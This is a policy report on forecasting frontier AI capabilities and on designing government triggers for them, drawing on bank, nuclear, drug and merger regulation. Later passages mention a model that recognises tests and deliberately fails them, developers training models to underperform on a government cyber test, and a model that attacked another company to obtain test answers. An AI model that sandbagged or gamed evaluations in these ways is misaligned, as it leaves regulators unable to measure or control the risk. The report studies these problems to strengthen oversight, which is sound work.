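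METR has warned about measurements of the newest models, and in May 2026 it called those above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. It had earlier noted that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks extend the range, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

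Increasing task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between length and difficulty was steadier for longer tasks, but a forecast of 160 hours goes well beyond most of the evidence.

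### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have answers a computer can check. Work inside a company is messier, and agents do worse at it. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished real research assignments without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

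Fitting curves like METR's to those figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, and at that rate the horizon would take another 31 months to reach 160 hours. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on only two points and OpenAI's staff may have set harder tasks as the agents improved.

On the same curves, the length of task that agents complete reliably (80% of the time) grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the companies' internal figures with estimates based on METR's tests and finds that, at this level of reliability, they differ by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the assignments may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap but probably not account for all of it.

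Officials should therefore choose the curve that fits the decision. An attacker can retry after a failure and easily tell whether a break-in worked, so METR's 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to when defences must be ready, though a cyber test would be better. A labour ministry planning for AI that replaces researchers would learn more from OpenAI's figures.

### What a late report costs

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, during a three-month reporting delay. By the time a developer reported a horizon of 27 hours, the best models would have reached about 48 hours. Over a year the horizon grows by a factor of about 10, so an annual report would be badly out of date by the time the next one came out.

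Officials can partly correct for this by multiplying an old figure by the expected growth, but that doesn't restore the preparation time they lost.

Suppose a country needs 12 months to harden its power grid, and a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in 9 months or 18. Each month of exposure counts as a loss of 10, and each month of finishing early counts as a loss of 1 because the money could have gone elsewhere. If work starts now, the grid is exposed for three months in the fast case and ready six months early in the slow one, so the expected loss is 18.

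Learning the exact arrival date today would let officials wait in the slow case, cutting the expected cost from 18 to 15. If they had received today's uncertain forecast three months ago and started then, the expected cost would have been 4.5. The head start therefore saves 13.5, compared with 3 for the exact date. This result depends on a month of exposure costing much more than finishing a month early. If both cost 10 a month, the head start would save nothing and the exact date would save 30.

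### What developers could add

Public measurements usually start after a model's release. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it lacks the capacity to test every notable model. It once listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon, when by some accounts GPT-5.5 had already caught up with Mythos Preview.

Developers have four kinds of information that could reach officials sooner. The estimates below use the timing of recent releases and the earlier example of a 13-week training run.

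| Information | How much sooner than public data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Five to seven months, if the developer reports a month before training and needs one to three months after it for further training and tests | Compute is a loose guide to capability |
| Test results for unreleased models | One to two months, if the developer reports when staff start using the model | Later training can change the results |
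| Internal trend lines | Up to seven months: OpenAI published its March figures in November | Each company measures differently |
| The developer's own forecasts | A year or more | The company may have reasons to sound optimistic or cautious |

Regular reports would be better for forecasting than reports tied to releases, because a trend line needs points at steady intervals. METR came to a similar view about risk after studying four companies' internal models. It considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at release.

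OpenAI's goals show why the wording of a forecast matters. In autumn 2025 the company announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on time and is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true because the goal didn't specify a success rate or how much help was allowed. A government that requests forecasts should ask for a named test, a score, a date and a probability, so that it can later check each company's accuracy.

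A small office could read the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a pilot in Britain with one policy manager and two technical experts, who would turn developers' reports into advice for standards bodies, regulators and national security planners. They also wanted companies to have assurances about how the government could use the information, so that no company would avoid running a test for fear of the result.

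### How governments use forecasts now

Britain has the most visible system. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and measures how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

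Defenders can use that lag to estimate when an open model will match a newly released one. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved the institute's hardest network. If the lag holds, an open model with similar abilities will appear between January and April 2027.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes broader predictions. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects threats to 2028, and in November the agency warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* ties that warning to a call for urgent investment in resilience, though the agency can only advise most of the organisations that would have to pay for it.

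The British government announced a package of AI defences in October (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Both agencies joined in the announcement, so their forecasts probably had some influence, but ministers had also just seen real incidents over the summer. Outsiders know less about the United States, where the federal testing body has stopped publishing its assessments.

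### How accurate past forecasts have been

Simple extrapolation of the long-run trend has underestimated how fast models improve on METR's tasks. The time horizon was one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, it would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, but models reached that level about 13 months earlier. An agency that had used the long-run trend to schedule its hiring would have been about a year late.

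A forecaster who allowed for faster growth did better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 27-hour horizon measured in November is close to her original prediction, but the comparison is not exact because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

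Government experts have also underestimated progress. AISI expected its hardest network to hold out for much longer than it did. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months rather than years (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Their forecast was closer, as the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks five months later.

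Forecasts of real work have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, describes AI improving fast enough to take over its own research within a few years. Naam calculates that its projected path overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of task that OpenAI's and Google's agents can reliably complete. Part of that gap comes from the difference between test tasks and office tasks, which *AI 2027* had little data on at the time.

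These predictions suggest planning for a range of dates and checking the plan against new data every few months, but they are too few to establish how reliable forecasters are in general.

### Is the public evidence already enough?

A sceptic could say that governments have all the data they need and lack only the will to act. METR has published its trend since March 2025, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. When a model breached AISI's hardest test network, the NCSC gave companies the same advice as before. Those who had already ignored several warnings would not have patched their systems if given more data.

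That is right about measures that make sense at any plausible speed of progress, such as fixing known flaws and hiring some testers, but less convincing for decisions that depend on the speed. The estimates above for a month-long task range from nine to 31 months. A law that takes two years to come into force would be far too late under the shortest estimate but in time under the longest. The public learned how far real work lags behind the tests only when OpenAI and Google released internal figures. Anthropic has released less, and its redactions to METR's October assessment kept much of the evidence private.

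Officials can check whether a decision depends on how fast capabilities grow by writing down what they would do if capabilities doubled every 3.6 months and what they would do if they doubled every seven months. If the two plans are the same, officials can start without asking developers for anything more.

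## What triggered action in other regulated industries

Regulators in some older industries have had written plans of this kind for decades. American bank regulators must take specified steps when a bank's capital falls too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, sends more inspectors when a plant's results cross published thresholds. Other reports only start an investigation or go straight to the public. The table compares seven American schemes.

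| Scheme | Variable | Who measures it | Line | Response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Capital as a share of assets | The bank; examiners check | Five categories | Set steps, up to closure | Orderly closures, but large losses |
| Nuclear plants | Shutdowns, equipment reliability, inspection findings | The plant and NRC inspectors | Four colours | Set levels of inspection | Inspectors found the serious problems, though they missed one for years |
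| Automated vehicles | Crashes | Manufacturer or operator | Any crash of a listed kind | None automatic | Investigations and recalls |
| Drug reactions | Suspected harm to patients | Doctors, patients and manufacturers | None fixed | Analysis, then usually a new label | Hundreds of label changes |
| Mergers | Planned deals | The merging companies | Value of the deal | A waiting period, usually 30 days | Officials rarely investigate deals they get no notice of |
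| Toxic releases | Pounds of each listed chemical | The factory, often by estimate | Amount made or used | Publication | Large reported cuts, some only on paper |
| Suspicious bank activity | Transactions that may involve crime | The bank | Usually $5,000 | None automatic | Police follow up few reports |

### Banks and the lag in capital ratios

The banking crisis of the 1980s cost American deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Regulators had often known which banks were in trouble. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 review of 72 cases, found that regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37 of them. They had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks.

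Congress removed some of that discretion the same year with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. The Act requires "prompt corrective action", a series of steps that become stricter as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. The stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the "least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund (12 U.S.C. § 1831o).

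GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the categories as they stood during the financial crisis. Regulators have since raised some of the ratios.

| Category | Total capital, as a share of assets weighted by risk | Core capital, as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
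| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter steps, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to meet every ratio to stay in the top two categories, so one bad figure is enough to move it down.

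The crisis that began in 2007 was the trigger's first serious test. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories. The trigger therefore caught 92% of the failures, and 47% of the banks it flagged went on to fail. The evaluation in the invented release decision was worth having even though only 14% of the models it flagged were dangerous.

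But all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that did not go through the process. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found a difference of only one to three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

The trigger came too late because reported capital lags behind a bank's actual losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $8 million in capital, a ratio of 8%. If $5 million of its loans become worthless, the ratio stays at 8% until the bank records the loss. It then drops to 3.2% (3 / 95), and the bank goes from well capitalized to undercapitalized in a single report. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less when they failed.

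Earlier warnings of failure were available. At the start of 2008, bad loans made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed and about 1.3% at healthy ones. GAO built a model from bad loans, earnings, easily sold assets and similar figures. The model put the chance of failure within a year at 20% for banks that would fail without triggering the process, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Of the 252 failed banks GAO checked, regulators had put 82.5% on their watch lists, a median of 631 days before failure.

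In many of these cases, regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the last days. The law allowed them to act on the early signs but required them to act only when capital was too low. More data would not have helped much, because they already had almost two years' warning.

An earlier trigger would also have had drawbacks, since some banks with many bad loans recover. GAO says regulators have to weigh the harm of disrupting a healthy bank against the harm of a failure. It recommended that they consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted some change. The UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011) summarises a report from that December in which a council of financial regulators discussed possible changes. Capital still determines the categories, though.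 Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalized on paper in March 2023, when its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and regulators closed it the next.

Officials told GAO that the scheme also helps state regulators resist pressure to keep a failing bank open, and that advance notice of a closure brings higher bids from buyers. Banks also hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. GAO's comparison of losses leaves out this benefit because it covers only failed banks.

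### Nuclear plants and their green indicators

The NRC introduced its current system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000, after critics called the previous one subjective and inconsistent. Each quarter, plant operators report the performance indicators listed in the NRC's *ROP Framework*. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year of running time. Up to three is rated green, more than three white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red.

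NRC inspectors work at every plant and look for problems that the indicators do not cover. They give each finding one of the same four colours, based on how much it raises the risk of an accident. The NRC then looks up the combined results in its Action Matrix, which links the assessment to the responses the agency must make, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a watchdog group. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) gives the matrix's rules.

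| Level | Results that put a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Standard inspections |
| 2 | One white, or two in different safety areas | Adds a follow-up inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | Two white in one area, any three white, or one yellow | Checks independently how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One red, several yellow, or a level 3 problem in one area for five or more quarters | Sends a large team and agrees an improvement plan; may order a shutdown |
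| 5 | An unacceptable margin of safety | Orders the plant to change or stop operating |

An inspection finding counts for at least four quarters, even if the operator fixes the problem immediately. This gives inspectors time to find out whether the problem was part of a wider decline.

A single figure can change what the government does. In 2016, one white indicator moved the second reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey to level 2 and led to an extra inspection, according to the NRC's *Action Matrix Summary*. From 2001 to 2005, 79 of the 103 US reactors received extra oversight at some point, and five reached level 4.

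But most of the serious warnings came from inspectors. In those five years, operators submitted more than 30,000 indicator reports, of which 156 were white and none was yellow or red. Inspectors made seven yellow findings and five red ones. The NRC had set the indicator thresholds so that about 5% of plants would cross each one, but fewer than 1% did. At one plant, the indicator for the sirens that warn local residents had always been green, even though the sirens sometimes failed.

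Plant managers told GAO that they watch the indicators closely and fix problems well before reaching a threshold. If so, the indicators are helping to keep plants safe, as intended. But an operator can also improve an indicator without improving the aspects of safety it doesn't measure.

The worst failure of the system was at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Less than half an inch of metal remained, according to a speaker at a U.S. House hearing. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum 2016) points out that the NRC announced the severity of the damage on the same day in April that it rated the plant among the country's best performers. GAO concluded that the NRC's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition. Government inspectors on site did not prevent this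 failure either.

The NRC later told inspectors to look for signs of a poor safety culture, such as staff ignoring procedures, because these might reveal a decline earlier. Some in the industry objected that this was too subjective. Operators also dispute the colours the NRC assigns to findings, because one white finding can put a plant in the bottom quarter of the industry. At the plants GAO reviewed, the NRC took between 24 and more than 200 days to settle the colour of a significant finding, which could delay extra inspections.

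Twenty years later, almost all results are green. NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors at the top performance level for 2025, and the other five were at level 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) calculates that the yearly number of indicators outside green fell by 86% between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024.

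Much of that improvement is probably real. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over the period, and unplanned shutdowns roughly halved. But every indicator that changed from green in the past ten years involved a sudden disturbance at a plant, which inspectors would examine individually anyway. The indicators now seem to help little in choosing which plants to inspect, though they may still encourage operators to be careful.

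In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its reactor oversight programme. Together with earlier and proposed changes, this reduces standard inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Because the separate inspection that checks the indicators found few errors, the staff had also proposed ending it and moving its important parts into other inspections. Most of the serious findings in the early years came from inspectors, so cutting their hours carries more risk than dropping some of the indicators would.

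### Reports that start an investigation

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, the most serious within days. Officials look for a pattern in the reports, open an investigation if they find one, and can order a recall if a defect makes the cars unsafe. No number of crashes automatically triggers any of these steps.

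In May 2024 the agency began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo over 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked cars. Waymo later recalled about 1,200 vehicles to update their software. The agency opened another investigation in October 2025 after news reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. The car had not hit anything, so the company had no crash to report. California's definition of an AI incident similarly leaves out some dangerous events that cause no harm.

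Misleading disclosures can also trigger action. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's report to the federal agency left out the dragging, but video from the car contradicted the company's account. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later paid a criminal fine for the false report. Officials could use logs and transcripts to check AI developers' reports in the same way, if they can get them.

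Reports of drug reactions are harder to interpret because patients often fall ill for other reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives about two million reports a year from manufacturers, doctors and patients. Analysts look for reactions that appear unusually often with one drug, using ratios such as

share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

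If 3% of reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 3. A ratio this high would justify a closer look, such as a study of medical records. The ratio is useful because analysts can calculate it without knowing how many people take the drug. It can still mislead them if news coverage prompts more people to report a particular reaction.

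A single adverse event report about a drug rarely proves anything, but the FDA often acts on a large collection of them. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) counted 603 possible problems that the FDA had identified from such reports between 2008 and 2019. The agency had finished assessing 413 of these problems and had acted on 322, almost always by changing the drug's label.

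The FDA also needed the legal power to act. A trial in 2000 linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, but the agency could not order a new warning and had to negotiate the wording with the manufacturer, Merck. The label changed in April 2002. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to order label changes.

### Merger notices and the 30-day clock

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If the agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead. The agencies can also demand more documents, as they do for roughly 2 to 3% of deals in most years. The companies must then wait until 30 days after supplying the documents, so they gain nothing by answering slowly. The agencies must persuade a court to block a deal permanently.

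Companies must report a merger when the value of the deal passes a threshold, although value is a weak indicator of whether the deal will harm competition. The threshold is used to select deals for review, and training compute could be used to select frontier models in much the same way.

A 2001 change in the law provides unusually good evidence that the notices matter. Congress raised the threshold for requiring a notice to $50 million, which exempted many smaller deals. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, even though officials could still legally investigate them, and that mergers between competitors of that size increased.

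Merging companies know in advance what will happen if officials miss the deadline, unlike developers in the federal AI review.

### Disclosure to the public

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Two years later, Congress required American factories to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Although the law did not require them to release less, the reported total fell by nearly half in the first decade of public data.

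Investors were one reason reported releases fell. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. But factories mostly estimate their releases, and part of the reduction came from new estimation methods or reclassified waste. Other environmental laws also became stricter in those years.

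*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) argues that public disclosure works only when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice the reaction and have a reason to respond. For example, customers see a hygiene grade in a restaurant window as they are choosing where to eat, and the owner can see them walk away.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) are much more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that ordinary people seldom read disclosures, often misunderstand those they do read, and face far too many of them. Legislators keep requiring more because disclosure seems cheap and few people oppose it.

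Both arguments are reasons to expect that long public safety frameworks will have little direct effect on chatbot users. Large customers, investors and journalists are better placed to react, but they need disclosures they can compare. They can compare factories by pounds of benzene, although two developers may mean different things by a "High" cyber risk.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies less to confidential reports, since officials can specialise in reading them. But officials can also receive too many.

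### Reports that police rarely follow up

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves crime, usually if it is worth at least $5,000. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, an office in the Treasury. The office received about 4.6 million of them from banks and other financial companies in the 2023 fiscal year. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 1.15 million hours, or a year's work for about 640 people. The office has roughly 300 staff, who also have other duties.

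In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, the median bank said law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. This figure may be too low, because banks want fewer reporting duties and may not know about every use of a report. Investigators can also search the database years later, and many say they do. The reports therefore have some value as an archive, but most do not lead to prompt action.

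Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that if regulators fine banks heavily for missing a crime but never for reporting an innocent customer, banks will report almost anything, and the useful reports will be harder to find. A broad duty to report AI incidents, backed by heavy fines, could have the same effect.

### What frontier AI has and what it lacks

The schemes that most clearly changed official decisions share several features.

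| Feature | Where it helped | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard units | Bank capital, toxic releases | Training compute has them, though the counting rules vary. Capability tests and incident counts do not |
| Outside checks | Nuclear inspections, bank examinations | Government tests, mostly by agreement; EU powers to demand access; independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Legal power to act | Bank closures, drug labels, vehicle recalls | Strong in the EU, disputed at the US federal level and missing from the state reporting laws |
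| Repeated events | Bank failures, drug reactions | Few serious incidents, and only a handful of leading developers |

The variables that matter most are the hardest to define standard units for. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Agreed tests would help, but new models soon become too capable for those tests to measure. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used many of the same indicators for 25 years.

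Outside checks take a lot of staff. In the 2005 fiscal year, NRC inspectors spent 411,490 hours on 103 reactors, the work of about 230 people. The size of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a national government could manage a comparable effort for a few developers, but it would be much harder for a state emergency office. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs to receive these reports: secure systems, technical expertise, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. It suggests sending cyber and biological information to different specialist agencies, so that no single office would have to understand everything.

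The shortage of repeated events may last longest. GAO could compare hundreds of failed banks with healthy ones to learn which figures had given early warning. If each of six AI developers had a 5% chance of a serious failure every year, one would occur about every three years. Regulators would wait decades for enough cases to set a threshold this way, and the technology would be very different by then.

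Researchers can partly make up for this in AI by rerunning an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and looking for signs that appear before the model does harm. Nobody can rerun a bank failure with fewer bad loans to see what changes. Reruns would show more about the model's behaviour than the company's, so researchers would still need real incidents to find out whether managers act on a warning.

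The bank evidence also suggests which AI disclosures should require a response. Incident reports resemble capital ratios because both reveal trouble once damage is under way. Test results for unreleased models and reports of unauthorised behaviour during training are more like bad loans, which give an earlier but noisier warning.

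## Fixing the government's response in advance

American regulators must generally close a bank whose tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. Closing the bank is a predefined response, meaning an action that a government has committed in writing to take if a variable crosses a stated threshold. The AI reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union contain many thresholds but almost no predefined responses. When a model's training compute passes 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the developer takes on new duties, but officials can still choose whether and how to respond.

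There are a few minor exceptions. California's emergency office must review each incident report and send the legislature a yearly summary. Under the US executive order, a model that meets the National Security Agency's cyber threshold qualifies for government review only if the developer volunteers it. Congress is also considering the AI Incident Reporting Act, which, as De Mooy points out, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident. None of these measures specifies what officials should do about the model after the review or notification.

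### If-then commitments

Developers have made more specific promises than governments have. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a particular precaution if its model can do a particular dangerous thing. The 12 company policies that METR compared share this basic design and set capability thresholds that require new safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies such capability levels, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

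These commitments bind the company, not the state. The company sets the threshold, usually runs the test, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can later rewrite the policy. California can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but even a clear breach would not require the state to do anything about the model.

A government could use the companies' own thresholds, for example by testing every model that its developer rates "High" for cyber risk. This would be quick to set up, but it would give companies a reason to raise their thresholds, because a cautious company with a low threshold would face more government tests than a careless one with a high threshold. A single threshold for all companies avoids this problem, though officials would have to choose it themselves.

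### The parts of a trigger

A complete rule has eight parts. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical U.S. rule for a cyber evaluation run before a model's public release. This rule would require a new law, because CAISI, the federal testing body, can currently test a model only if the developer agrees.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | What officials look at | The number of successes when a model attacks a hardened simulated network 20 times, with safeguards off and $500 of computing per attempt |
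| Line | Which reading counts | Four or more successes |
| Measurer | Whose reading counts | CAISI, which also records the model version and any faults in the set-up |
| Response | What the government must do | After one test over the line, CAISI warns banks, hospitals and power companies within two days and retests the model on a different network within ten. If the retest is also over the line, only vetted defenders may use the model until its safeguards pass a separate test |
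| Waiver | Who may decide not to respond | The Commerce Secretary, who must enter written reasons in a public log within a week |
| Time limit | When the response ends | After 30 days, unless officials name a law that lets them continue |
| Appeal | Who can correct a mistake | A panel outside the Commerce Department, which must answer within ten days |
| Revision date | When officials reconsider the line | Every six months, or sooner if all the leading models cross it |

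The threshold is four successes in 20 attempts because a single success is too little evidence. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will probably succeed at least once in 20, but it has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding four or more times. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of doing so.

A rule like this could have changed the US government's decisions. Based on the British results from December, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under the threshold and both Astra models far over it, yet GPT-5.6 is the only one of the three that the government is publicly known to have limited. Officials did not have these results in June, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

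Officials can publish the threshold while keeping the test secret. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades they listed unclassified thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. A developer could know that the threshold is four successes in 20 without seeing the test network. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. They cannot predict this from a capability threshold because nobody knows the model's score at that point, so a rule would probably need a compute or spending threshold to determine which models CAISI tests.

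The waiver and the appeal are important but easy to leave out. If nobody can waive the response, officials will be tempted to dispute the measurement whenever the response looks foolish. De Mooy suggests a public log of waivers and a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress when the reviewing agency fails to report. For appeals, De Mooy would give the developer a stated way out of the restriction and, apart from narrow national security redactions, the evidence and reasoning in writing. In June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

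For the revision date, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended several techniques in its comments on a draft of California's study of frontier AI policy. A law can require periodic reviews, name a capable body to update the threshold, and give that body the information and expertise it needs. A clause stating the law's purpose also helps, because whoever changes the threshold later has to know what it was for. In the example, the purpose is to find models that could break into a well-defended company without human help. Once every leading model can do that, the threshold no longer distinguishes them, and CAISI needs a harder network.

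### What a retest adds

Suppose developers release ten models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. In an average year the test raises 0.8 true alarms (1 × 0.8) and 0.9 false ones (9 × 0.1), so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. If officials run a second, independent and equally accurate test on each flagged model, the true alarms fall to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) and the false ones to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1).

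| Models flagged by | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Both tests, if independent | 0.64 | 0.09 | 88% |
| Both tests, if half the first test's false alarms come from a fault that the retest shares | 0.64 | About 0.5 | 56% |

The retest removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous models. The number that escape rises from 0.2 a year to 0.36. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the response costs. Let a dangerous release cost 100, a retest 1 and a restriction R, and assume that a restriction prevents the whole loss and that the developer holds the model back during the retest. The expected yearly costs are

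restrict after one flag: 1.7R + 20

restrict only after both: 0.73R + 36 + 1.7

Waiting for the retest costs less if R is above about 18. A warning to hospitals and power companies costs much less than 18, so CAISI should send it after the first flag. Keeping a major product off the market might cost 30, in which case waiting reduces the yearly cost from 71 to about 60. This is the main argument for a mild first step, which officials can take on weak evidence because a false alarm does little damage.

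Real retests are not fully independent of the first test. All the Zero Energy runs used one network with a misconfigured router, so repeating them there would have repeated any false alarm that the router caused. Two teams may also give the model the same tools, or make the same mistake about how closely the simulation resembles a real company. If half the first test's false alarms come from a shared fault, the retest leaves about 0.5 false alarms a year instead of 0.09, and waiting for it is worthwhile only if a restriction costs more than about 31.

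That is why the invented rule requires a different network for the retest. Using a different team would also help. Neither change would help much with a model that recognises tests and deliberately fails them, since it could do the same in the retest.

### Rules against discretion

The first argument for fixing responses in advance is speed. In a commentary on a House bill, LawAI argues that even if the June export controls on Anthropic's models were justified, officials were apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise using legally doubtful powers. The company received no due process. LawAI considers this a serious problem that Congress should fix with legislation. With a written rule, officials would not have had to search for a legal power and could have spent that time on a second test.

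Companies and their customers can also plan around a rule. On the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, Sam Altman called the government's request "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. If the government had published a threshold and a fixed time limit, OpenAI could have told customers weeks earlier that the launch might slip, and by how long.

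The third advantage is resistance to pressure. A developer with a finished model and a launch date will press hard for an exception, while the people a cyberattack might harm do not know that they would be the victims. Bank regulators in the 1980s had wide discretion and often used it to put off unpleasant decisions. A fixed response does not remove the pressure, but an official who gives way has to sign a waiver. It also protects a developer that is out of favour with the government, since officials have to apply the same rule to its competitors.

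However, rules cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. Before July 2026, few officials would have written a trigger for a model that attacks another company to find the answers to a test. The hypothetical cyber rule might not have helped with Fable 5 either, because the dispute was more about its safeguards and foreign access than its ability. A government could fix its response to known dangers and keep a general emergency power for surprises, but that power would need its own time limit and appeal process. Otherwise officials may prefer it to the rules every time.

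A threshold also becomes outdated once every new model crosses it. Setting a revision date helps only if the agency meets it. If the agency misses its six-month review, it will restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones. It is therefore safer for an outdated rule to become a duty to test and warn than to keep restricting models automatically.

Gaming is harder to address. A developer could train a model to do badly on the kind of network CAISI uses, or submit an early version and improve it after the test. Secret tasks and a retest after any major change would make both harder. LawAI advises lawmakers to judge a definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is and how flexible it is. These aims conflict, because developers can more easily stay just below a clear threshold.

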